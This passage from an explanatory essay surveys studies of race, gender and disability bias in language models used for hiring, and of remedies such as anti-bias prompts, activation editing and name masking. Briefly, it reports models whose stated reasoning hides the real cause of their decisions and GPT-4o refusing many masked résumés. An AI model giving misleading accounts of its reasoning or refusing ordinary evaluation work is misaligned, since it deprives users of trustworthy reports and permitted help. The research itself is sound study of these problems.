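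The hypothesis can be made to fit different results because it does not specify which answer people approve of. When two applications are identical, the approved answer may be a tie, especially if the request looks like an audit. A result supports the hypothesis only if we could have predicted the approved answer beforehand.

### Labels, names and dialect

The idea draws heavily on research on dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) gave models tweets in African American English and in Standard American English, then had them complete sentences about each writer without mentioning race. The models linked African American English with negative traits such as laziness, and the dialect also affected their decisions about people. When the prompts named African Americans as a group, the models wrote about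 them more favourably. Training on human feedback did not remove the hidden prejudice. Those models are now old, but the approved-answer hypothesis predicts this contrast.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B. The models had to attach the word "black" or "white" to negative concepts, so an unbiased model would choose "black" half the time. The base model chose it 64.1% of the time and the tuned model 91.4%. When the prompt included racially distinctive names, the tuned model's figure fell to 38.5%, meaning it chose "white" more often. The 91.4% figure may not reflect any view of people, since English often uses "black" for bad things, and the paper suggests that the tuned model treats the words as colours. But the reversal when the prompt signals race fits the hypothesis well.

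However, visible identity is not always enough. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people, but still preferred men's names when choosing someone to lead a management workshop. If the hypothesis is right, the request must also resemble one for which the model learned an approved answer, such as judging an insult or comparing job applicants.

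The closest evidence on hiring comes from résumés without names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 neutral résumés suited to Singapore. Each version suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two sexes through languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities. Eighteen models favoured the versions associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, whereas audits that use labels or names mostly find an advantage for women. The cues were strong enough for the models to identify the groups accurately.

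The reversal is less clear than it looks. Languages can be real qualifications, and hobbies may suggest social class or personality, so the models could have been responding to more than ethnicity and sex. The label audits were also set in other countries' job markets and mostly tested other models. Tan and colleagues also found that asking a model to explain its choice may increase the bias, though having to justify the choice would presumably make it more careful to give the approved answer.

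Tonneau and colleagues compared the cues directly, using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a label, a first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation, and the user's sex through all of these except dialect. Of the nine combinations of model and topic, eight for race and eight for sex had at least two cues that gave clearly opposite results. An audit with a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for sex.

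Much of this instability has little to do with demographic groups. One model, OLMo-2, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than that of either other model. It was apparently responding to the grammar and vocabulary. Earlier conversations also change a prompt's length and reading level. Such effects fit neither a taste nor an inference about race, and they don't support the approved-answer hypothesis either, because the model had not recognised the group. Names and labels agreed much better, with a correlation of about 0.84 between the changes they caused across prompts. This is some reassurance for hiring audits, since most use one or the other.

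The result that fits the hypothesis least well comes from a follow-up to the dialect research. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three tuned models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each pair expressing the same intent in the two dialects. The models scored the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated African American English less favourably when shown one tweet at a time. The gap grew when they were shown both versions together, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects. If naming a group were enough to trigger the approved answer, naming the dialects should have narrowed the gap.

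A defender of the hypothesis could say that labelling a dialect differs from labelling a person. The prompts asked about the content of a tweet, and the researchers deliberately avoided describing who wrote it. The name "Standard American English" may also suggest that the other version is substandard. This defence is reasonable, but it narrows the hypothesis to requests that identify people and ask for a judgment about them.

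Some effects of names have no consistent direction. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined résumé summaries written by language models, which a recruiter or another model might then use. Changing the name altered how a summary framed the same content, and the differences carried over into hiring judgments, but no group consistently gained. An applicant can still lose a job because of such a difference, yet taste, group-based inference and overcorrection do not predict this pattern.

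### Job adverts that change the tilt

If models respond to the situation as well as the group, the wording of a job advert should affect their recommendations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested this on six small open models, which rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompts stated the candidate's race or sex and kept all qualifications the same.

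For race, the researchers wrote 20 pairs of adverts, with the same job title within each pair. One version used inclusive phrases such as "equal employment opportunity", while the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

| Candidate | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |
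| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |

The advantage of Black over White candidates was 1.29 points with the inclusive adverts and 0.09 with the others. A fixed taste cannot explain such a large change, and neither can a belief about ability, because the candidates were equally qualified in both conditions. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the pattern with inclusive adverts "prosocial overcorrection".

The approved-answer hypothesis predicts this pattern, but a borrowed taste could also produce it. Some of the inclusive adverts welcomed candidates from under-represented backgrounds, so a model could reasonably infer that the employer wanted them. The question was also about how well the job suited the candidate, and a Black candidate might be better off with an employer that welcomes Black staff. To separate these explanations, a researcher could put the language about fairness somewhere unrelated to the employer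 and ask which candidate would do the job better.

Wording affected women too. Their scores fell from 7.53 with adverts that stressed cooperation and support to 6.72 with adverts that stressed competition and dominance, a statistically significant drop. Men's scores fell from 7.11 to 6.85, which was not significant. The two kinds of advert also had different job titles, but the difference for women remained when the models saw only the descriptions. This looks more like an old stereotype about who suits which job than a tendency to give answers people approve of, since competitive wording does not obviously suggest that people would approve of marking women down.

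### Biases that the reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may leave out the cause of a tilt. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in seven models' decisions on job applications, loans and university admissions. Another language model read a small sample of applications and suggested features that might influence a decision, then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one such feature. The researchers counted a feature as an unstated bias if it significantly changed the decisions and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

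In one example, the researchers added a sentence about religion to a loan application. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version because of the applicant's debts and approved the other because their creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often overall and cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases.

In six of the models, all 22 unstated gender biases favoured women, and all 21 unstated biases about race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. The hiring effects were about three to five percentage points. The counts overstate the evidence because the pipeline often tested one bias in several ways, such as changing a pronoun and then a first name. They also exclude biases that a model stated. All the hiring decisions were for one software engineering job, so they cannot show whether the advantage for women holds in other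 occupations.

The seventh model, Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned demographics far more often. For one feature related to race, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It cited diversity as a reason to admit university applicants, but called demographics irrelevant to a loan. This is consistent with the model having learned which reasons are acceptable in each setting.

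The absence of the group from a model's stated reasons is much weaker evidence for overcorrection. A model with a taste for women might also leave sex out of its reasons, as might one that used sex to estimate ability. The bias also runs in the same direction across three kinds of decision, which is some evidence for a general taste. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest overcorrection as a possible cause but say that they have no direct evidence for it. They do establish that a model's written reasoning cannot show that the model is unbiased.

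### People do these things too

An economist could reply that none of this is peculiar to machines, because people's judgments also depend on how candidates are presented. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, found that people relied more on gender stereotypes when they assessed candidates one at a time, and more on past performance when they compared candidates directly. Side-by-side comparison reduced gender bias in people but increased the dialect bias that Kondapally and colleagues measured in models.

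People also give socially acceptable answers. Hofmann and colleagues compare their models to people who claim "not to see color" while holding negative beliefs about racial groups. And people may not know why they prefer a candidate. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite Rivera's research on elite firms, where interviewers favoured candidates who shared their leisure interests and described this as judging fit. Such a recruiter's explanation omits class and race, much as Claude Sonnet 4's omitted religion.

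Becker's theory can explain some of this behaviour if employers care about approval. The cost an employer attaches to hiring from a group, *d*, would then depend on who is watching. A model trained to please raters could have a similar taste, derived from the raters instead of from customers. But the theory would then lose its most useful prediction, a stable trade-off rate, because any change in how strongly the model favours a group could reflect a change in the imagined audience.

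If a model has borrowed its taste from the employer, it should respond when the employer states its wishes, whereas a trained habit might not change. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, five models continued to favour women in a Japanese setting after the prompt told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender. This suggests that the models were not just trying to please that employer. Their preference could be a habit from training, but it could also be an ordinary taste or a belief that the instruction failed to suppress.

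The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that models discriminate in a wholly new way. Theories of taste and inference also simplify human behaviour, and they were never meant to predict how an answer changes with the wording of a question. Still, a researcher who classifies every bias in a model as either taste or inference will sometimes mistake a response to a label or phrase for an attitude to a group.

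### When one model decides for many employers

Human employers discriminate in different ways. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, some favoured men and others favoured women, so an applicant who loses out at one company may have an advantage at the next. Wang and colleagues point out that human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of employers, which regulators can in principle deal with one by one. The tilts in tuned models appear across developers, so if many employers adopt similar models, an applicant may face the same tilt everywhere.

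*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of shared hiring software, examined algorithms that scored how applicants played online games, rather than language models. The data came from the assessment company pymetrics and covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained an algorithm to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The algorithms recommended about 58% of applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

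Under the four-fifths rule, a common American guideline, a selection process deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is well within the rule. But 10.6% of individual positions breached the rule for Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. The corresponding figures for Asian applicants were 5.3% and 14.7%. As Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains, pooling positions can hide such disparities, because a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs may look fair on average.

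The algorithms also tended to reject the same people repeatedly. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each algorithm had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, only about 3% (0.418⁴) would have got none. This is a rough comparison, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce when they used each position's actual rejection rate. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so the same poor result could count against the applicant at more than one employer.

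Repeated rejection does not prove that the software was at fault. Some applicants may have been weak candidates for every job they chose, and the researchers had no independent measure of ability. They argue that the pattern is distinctive because rejections in the experiment by Kline and colleagues were close to what independent decisions would produce. This contrast is weakened by the design of that experiment, which used fictitious résumés written to be about equally appealing, so even employers who agreed perfectly about quality would have had little reason to reject the same ones. The team's simulation gives better evidence of how far exclusion went. They ran 939 real applicants through 495 pymetrics algorithms, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52.

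Bone and colleagues found comparable evidence in language models. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of their ten models usually chose the rival. If each model had an independent and equal chance of favouring either candidate, this would happen to 11 in 1,024 candidates, or about 1%. The actual rate was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for tuned ones. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications. With demographic differences removed, the average correlation between two models' decisions was 0.377 higher for tuned models than for base models, while the correlation between their demographic biases was only 0.092 higher.

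Not everyone accepts that *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many employers rely on the same or similar software, is harmful because it excludes people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, shared software leaves just as many people without work as varied software does. An employer whose first choice has taken another job must hire someone further down the list, so rejection by one employer does not mean rejection by all. This is right about the total, except when searches fail because every employer pursues the same few people. But if the software used by different employers disfavours the same group, more of the people left without work can come from that group. Age was the clearest case in the experiment by Bone and colleagues, where the tuned models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones.

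## What each explanation implies for reducing the tilts

When many employers use similar models, repairing one model could help applicants at all those employers, but a bad repair could spread a new bias just as widely.

The cause of a tilt determines which repairs can work. If a model uses group membership to guess at missing facts, better information about the applicant should shrink the tilt. If the model simply has a taste for one group, that information won't help, and the repair has to stop group membership from influencing the decision. If post-training overcorrected for bias, the post-training has to change, and more anti-bias examples of the same kind could make the tilt worse. If the model has learned to respond to a visible label, hiding the label may remove the tilt in a test but not in real use, where hobbies or dialect still reveal the group.

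### Better information and corrected beliefs

In the signal-extraction model, more information shrinks a gap but never quite removes it. Take two groups that average 50 and 46, and a test with a reliability of 0.5. The mean of *n* such tests has a reliability of n ÷ (n + 1), so the gap between two applicants with the same mean score is

gap = 4 ÷ (n + 1)

One test leaves a gap of 2 points, three tests leave 1 point, and 19 tests leave 0.2. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few good measurements, such as a sample of the applicant's work. If the groups really are equal, correcting the false belief that they differ removes the gap at once. If the belief is accurate, the employer can reduce the gap only by learning more about the individual or keeping the group out of the decision.

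Giving the model more information about each candidate probably would not reduce the advantage for women, which was larger in the experiment by Wang and colleagues when résumés included work experience. It is worth trying against the disability penalty, which was smaller on those résumés but did not disappear.

### Anti-bias instructions

An employer who rents access to a model cannot retrain it, but can add an instruction to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions on 111 real résumés from IT workers, changing only the names and pronouns. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another forbade discrimination against or in favour of disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest warned that a well-intentioned hiring system might consistently favour one group.

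With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models. When the researchers added Meta's name, the job locations and the company's description of its culture, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps in favour of women followed a similar pattern but were generally smaller. These figures are averages over the four instructions. In some combinations of model, prompt and instruction, the gap reached 15 points.

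Meta's description praised varied backgrounds, but gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity, and gaps also appeared with a description of Palantir. This is evidence against the explanation that the models were following the employer's apparent wishes. It is weaker evidence against the approved-answer hypothesis, because the anti-bias instructions still raised the subject of race and gender. Every condition in the main comparison included such an instruction, so the comparison does not show how large the gaps would have been without one.

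*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* does make that comparison, using Japanese résumés. On a ten-point scale, women scored 0.162 points higher than men with the ordinary prompt and 0.137 points higher when the prompt told the models to ignore name and gender. The 95% interval for the change runs from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. The instruction may have had no effect, and it probably removed no more than about two fifths of women's advantage.

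Asking a model to explain its answers is no more dependable. When Karvonen and Marks asked the three commercial models to give a sentence or two of reasoning before each answer, the racial gap under Meta's description disappeared. It returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In the Singapore experiment, Tan and colleagues measured the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated groups on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for reasons raised the average difference from 0.065 to 0.072 when models compared two résumés, and from 0.063 to 0.072 when they scored résumés one at a time. Some of the 18 models improved and others got worse, but there was no statistically significant tendency in either direction.

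In the tests by Karvonen and Marks, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so it did not reveal the bias.

### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all, by editing the models' internal activity as they read each application. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. The researchers averaged these points separately for simple invented scenarios about Black people and about White people. The line between the two averages gave a race direction, as with the expertise direction described earlier. Before using it, they divided each number by its usual spread so that a few very large numbers would not dominate. They found a gender direction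 in the same way.

The edit then moves every point to the middle of the line:

new point = old point − (p − b) × u

Here *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, *p* is the old point's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose the two groups' averages lie at 3 and −1, so the midpoint is 1. A point at 2.6 moves back by 1.6 and a point at −0.5 moves forward by 1.5, so both end up at 1. Whatever the point represents in other directions stays the same. The researchers applied the edit at every token and in every layer. A simpler method, which sets the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

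The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models, usually to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only cue to race, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. This suggests the college gap came from race and not just the colleges' prestige.

The next table shows the costs. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the interview rates come from the realistic prompts.

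| Model | MMLU score, before | MMLU score, after | Interview rate, before | Interview rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of knowledge was small except in Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to removing bias, but that cannot fully explain this model's 13.5-point rise. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would have added only 12 points to the average. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient in general, so an employer would have to reset the cut-off after applying it.

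The method needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies that sell the use of their models do not normally provide. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for bias between Black and White candidates and between men and women. They also cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, whose edits to two small models removed about half of the racial bias but worked poorly on differently worded prompts.

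An edit can also change a model's behaviour without removing the demographic information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a test that shifted Llama-2-7B's activations from one gender towards the other. The model then preferred words for the new gender in 92.6% of cases, but a newly trained classifier could still recover the original gender 99.3% of the time. This method adds a direction instead of moving every point to a midpoint, so the result does not contradict Karvonen and Marks. But it does show that an equal hiring rate does not prove that the model no longer encodes the applicant's gender.

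In principle, the edit can suppress any taste, belief or trained habit that depends on how the model represents the group, so its success does not show which of them caused the tilt. The edit would not reduce effects like those Tonneau and colleagues observed in OLMo-2, which changed its advice in response to dialect without recognising the user's race.

### Hiding the group from the model

Removing names is simpler, and it works if nothing else identifies the group. In the Japanese experiment, replacing each name with a placeholder cut the advantage for women from 0.139 points to 0.004. This was bound to happen because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions. However, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés with placeholders.

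Most real résumés contain other clues. Tan and colleagues tested how well models could identify the applicant's group from résumés without names. They used the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications and has a maximum of 1. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. The researchers then removed the clues from the résumés step by step and repeated the test with Gemini 3 Flash:

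| Clues left in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
| Languages | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.861 |
| All of these and hobbies | 0.972 | 0.980 |

Languages alone revealed ethnicity, while several weaker clues together revealed gender. The researchers chose clues that were recognisable, and 32 human volunteers also identified the groups almost perfectly, so ordinary résumés may reveal less. Deleting the whole section would hide most of this information, but it would also hide languages and activities that might be useful in the job.

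Masking names could even reverse a tilt, as the approved-answer hypothesis predicts. When the 18 models scored these résumés one at a time, the male versions ranked above the female ones in all four ethnic groups. Only a test of the same résumés with and without names could show whether masking caused this. Until then, an employer who masks names should check the results for the opposite bias.

A stricter kind of masking limits what can reach the decision. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests a system in which the language model only extracts specified facts from an application, and a fixed rule written in ordinary code makes the decision. Under this system, changing an irrelevant detail, such as a name or the prestige of a credential, never changed a hiring decision, with an upper confidence limit of 1.1%. This is weaker evidence about demographic tilts than it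 seems, because there was little demographic bias to remove. When the models decided freely, changing a name or race altered decisions no more often than trivial changes of wording did. The clearer gain was for credential prestige, since changing it had altered hiring decisions 10.9% of the time.

The method also depends on accurate extraction. Across all ten kinds of decision in the study, GPT-5.2 became less consistent, and the share of changed decisions rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts differently each time. The employer still has to choose a fair rule. One that deducts points for every gap in employment would penalise people who had taken time off to have children or recover from an illness, even if the model extracted the dates neutrally.

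### Changing the post-training

If post-training taught models to favour women, the most direct remedy is to change the post-training. Adding more examples that defend women would probably increase the advantage, because ordinary preference tuning keeps rewarding a model for widening the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Similar examples about disabled people might still help, since models penalise disabled candidates, who also appear less often in the published data. A developer therefore needs to adjust the examples for each group separately.

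A better-balanced collection would include objections to prejudice against men as well as women, and cases in which a man and a woman compete and their sex should make no difference. One-sided collections may lack such cases. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that supervised training on balanced data reduces differences in how models describe men and women. The effect of such training on hiring decisions remains to be tested. The paper also argues that preference tuning is less suitable for setting firm requirements, because it teaches only that one answer is better than another.

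Developers can also change the training objective so that it no longer rewards overcorrection. The method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* trains a model to forget stereotypes while retaining examples that contradict them, and swaps datasets during training to keep the bias from reversing. It reduced stereotyping without causing a reversal.

Demir and colleagues built a stopping point into reinforcement learning itself. Their model writes several answers to two prompts that differ only in, say, whether the user is a man or a woman. A simple program rewords the answers written for the man so that they refer to a woman. The reward model then scores both sets under the woman's prompt, and the training adds a penalty:

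penalty = ½ × (average score of her answers − average score of his reworded answers)²

The same comparison takes place under the man's prompt. Scoring both sets under one prompt cancels the reward model's general preference for prompts about men. If the two sets average 6 and 5, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is zero if the averages are equal and 0.5 again if they become 5 and 6, so reversing the gap doesn't reduce it.

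This method produced the most even-handed open-ended answers of the five training methods compared, and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. But the gap in yes-or-no decisions still grew during training, though more slowly than under ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers mixed in other kinds of prompt, the gap ended as large as it did without the penalty. One likely reason is that the reward model scores how good an answer is, and two equally good answers can still lead to different decisions. The experiment used one small model, so it shows that the approach is feasible but not that it would remove the tilts in commercial models. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) proposes the complementary remedy of imposing fairness constraints on the reward model before using it to train other models.

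A method may work on one test of bias but not on another. Demir and colleagues also trained a model to assign similar probabilities to the next word in both versions of a prompt. The model did well on multiple-choice tests of bias, but when asked about the role of a "female change management executive", it described a job devoted to gender inclusion, while the male version got a general account of managing change. Kondapally and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning reduced dialect bias when models rated one tweet at a time, but increased it for traits such as intelligence and laziness when models compared two tweets.

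A model trained to ignore a cue in one position may still follow it in another. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, used four methods to train two models to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". In training, the hint always came before the question. The training worked well when the hint also came first in the test, but usually much less well when it came after the answer options. When the hint came at the very end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. Hints are not demographic labels, but a hiring model trained on applications that always state the group in the same place might similarly still be influenced by the group when it is stated elsewhere.

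Training against one bias can also damage other abilities. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) scored models on a measure that combines language ability with avoidance of stereotypes. Methods aimed at racial bias lowered the average score on race by 1.70 points and the score on professions by 3.20. A developer who reduces a racial tilt should therefore retest how the model treats other groups and how well it judges qualifications.

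### Why disability needs a different remedy

Most of these remedies aim to make a model treat an applicant as it would without information about the applicant's group. That can be unfair to disabled applicants. Suppose two applicants score 60 on a timed test, but one is blind and took it without the screen-reading software she normally uses. Her score probably understates her ability. A model that isn't told about her disability, or whose internal activity no longer represents disability, will treat the two scores as equal evidence of ability.

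Wang and colleagues connect the legal duty to make reasonable adjustments with the *social model of disability*, which holds that disadvantage comes partly from barriers in people's surroundings. An employer cannot make an adjustment without knowing that someone needs it. This need not conflict with the equal-treatment standard, because the two applicants in the example have the same scores but did not take the test under equivalent conditions.

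Disclosure also has risks. Wang and colleagues cite studies finding that American disability law did not improve disabled workers' employment and pay, or even reduced them, partly because the duty to make adjustments can make these workers seem more expensive to hire.

Keeping silent may not protect an applicant either. Suppose one applicant in ten is disabled, and half of the disabled applicants and a tenth of the others decline to answer a question about disability. Out of every 100 applicants, 5 disabled people and 9 others decline, so a silent applicant has a 36% chance of being disabled (5 ÷ 14). A model that penalises disability and draws this inference will mark silent applicants down. In Kamruzzaman and Kim's experiment, all five models chose silent candidates less often than those who reported no disability. GPT-4o-mini chose them even less often than candidates who disclosed a disability,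 which this inference cannot explain. To protect applicants by hiding answers, the employer would have to hide everyone's answers, including refusals to answer.

Training a model to ignore disability in some situations and consider it in others would be better in theory, but it is hard. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, hints that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints that named a wrong one. The models learned to give hints less weight without learning when a hint was useful.

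Demir and colleagues tried to teach the distinction. They sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts about race or gender into 1,737 where the answer should stay the same, 379 where it should differ (as in some questions about health risks) and 466 where either would be acceptable. They applied the penalty only to the first category. The model still used demographic information in open-ended answers that needed it, but on multiple-choice questions where different treatment was correct, it did worse than a model trained without the penalty. The experiment did not cover disability, where the right adjustment also varies from person to person.

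Separating the two tasks is safer for now. A person or a separate system would handle requests for adjustments, arrange a fair test and correct any result obtained under unsuitable conditions. The hiring model would then receive the corrected result without the disability label or the request. The blind applicant, for example, would retake the test with her software, and the model would receive only her new score.

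## What a demographic tilt shows about a model's values, and how to audit it

A developer can often remove a tilt without finding out whether it reflected the model's values, but the answer matters outside hiring. A model that overreacts to the words "Gender: Female" has a narrow fault, whereas one that cares more about women than about men might act on that preference in medical advice, sentencing or any other use. AI researchers call a model *misaligned* when it pursues something other than what its developers or users want. A demographic tilt isn't enough to show misalignment, because a model's choices may not reflect its values, for several reasons.

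### From choices to values

Suppose a model picks the woman in 53 out of 100 pairs of equally qualified candidates. It may be favouring whoever comes first in the prompt or reacting to a phrase in the job advert, rather than responding to gender. An auditor can control for both by balancing the order and rewording the prompt, and the advantage for women mostly remains. The advantage for Black applicants is less robust, since it often disappears when only a name indicates race.

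Beliefs are harder to rule out as the cause. A model that values only good work may pick women because it expects them to do better work. If that expectation is false, the developer has a factual error to correct, but the model's values could still be exactly what the developer wanted. Economists' tests could separate beliefs from preferences, but no study described so far has run all of them on one model.

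A value should also affect different kinds of decisions, but in Rozado's experiments the models barely protected women from layoffs and evictions. This is evidence against a general concern for women and suggests that the tilt is tied to competitions for a benefit.

Even a preference that passed all these tests would be a misalignment only if it conflicted with what somebody wanted. If a developer meant its model to favour under-represented candidates, the tilt shows that the training worked, though critics or a court might object to the developer's values. If the developer wanted equal treatment, the same tilt is a failure. Anthropic probably didn't intend Claude 2's preference for women, since its own researchers treated the preference as discrimination in their study and looked for prompts to reduce it. A developer may also have given hiring no thought, in which case the tilt is an accident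 and the developer's intentions can't determine whether it is a misalignment.

No common view of fairness supports the penalty for disabled candidates, and it is hard to imagine a developer wanting it. The results for women and Black applicants are harder to judge because the verdict depends on which standard of fairness the auditor applies.

### Three standards of fairness

The equal-treatment standard is the easiest to check. The auditor changes the demographic label, and any systematic change in the decision is a breach. The standard's defenders argue that nobody should lose a job over something irrelevant to the work, and that a man who loses out to an equally qualified woman has usually done nothing to cause women's disadvantages. Critics reply that identical records can hide unequal starting points. Some mean that the record is inaccurate because it understates the disadvantaged person's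 ability. Others mean that, as a matter of justice, society owes the person something even if the record is accurate.

People who make the claim about justice may instead think that a decision-maker should favour the disadvantaged candidate when two candidates are equally qualified. They can appeal to affirmative action or to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. But Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and applying his principle to a single vacancy requires a further argument.

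This standard would excuse less of the models' behaviour than it first seems to. It permits a preference between equally qualified applicants, but the models in the experiment by Wang, Shen and Thaler also favoured women over men with somewhat better records. It also directs help to whoever is worst off. Human employers penalise disabled applicants most and, on average, do not penalise women. Yet the models favour women everywhere and mark disabled applicants down, a pattern that a developer trying to help the disadvantaged is unlikely to have chosen.

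Under a third standard, the model should recognise differences between groups where they matter and ignore them where they don't. Wang, Phan and colleagues argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that researchers have neglected this standard. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups alike. Their examples of the harm include Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Another example is a shop that bans hats. It may have to make an exception for an applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap, so a model that gives the same answer for both gets the law wrong.

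Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Four sets are *descriptive*, which means that they ask about facts, such as which groups a law allows an employer to prefer. The other four are *normative*, which means that they ask what should happen and depend on values that the researchers state. The test has two scores:

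difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was right)

Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always answered "both the same" would score zero on difference awareness but pass most of the older benchmarks.

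Of the ten models tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B seldom scored above 0.75 on either measure, though both were nearly perfect on two older benchmarks. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias lowered its difference awareness in nearly every case, and sometimes made it withdraw a correct statement, such as that women are over-represented in an occupation. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

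When a male and a female applicant are alike in every relevant way, this standard gives no general reason to prefer the woman. But one of the normative sets includes questions about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit an under-represented group, and counts "yes" as correct. A person can support wider recruitment and still judge each application without regard to race. A model trained to give the approved answer about recruitment might not learn that distinction, so a developer who improves difference awareness should check that the change hasn't introduced a hiring tilt.

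### Predicting a choice and making one

A model may predict that an employer will pick a White man without favouring him itself. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built around this distinction, called the Normative–Descriptive Calibration Benchmark. The Amazon team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each scenario describes two people with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group, such as White men, and one with a combination of disadvantaged identities, such as a Black working-class woman. The model being tested answers each scenario twice, once predicting who is likely to get the better outcome and once deciding who should.

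Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers by whether they favoured the privileged person, favoured the disadvantaged person or treated both equally. A human annotator agreed with it on 98.8% of a sample of 720. The main score is

separation = share of equal verdicts when deciding − share of equal verdicts when predicting

In hiring, GPT-5.5 gave an equal verdict in 56% of its decisions and 100% of its predictions, so its separation is 0.56 − 1.00 = −0.44. Averaged over the six settings, the six models ranged from −0.14 to +0.55:

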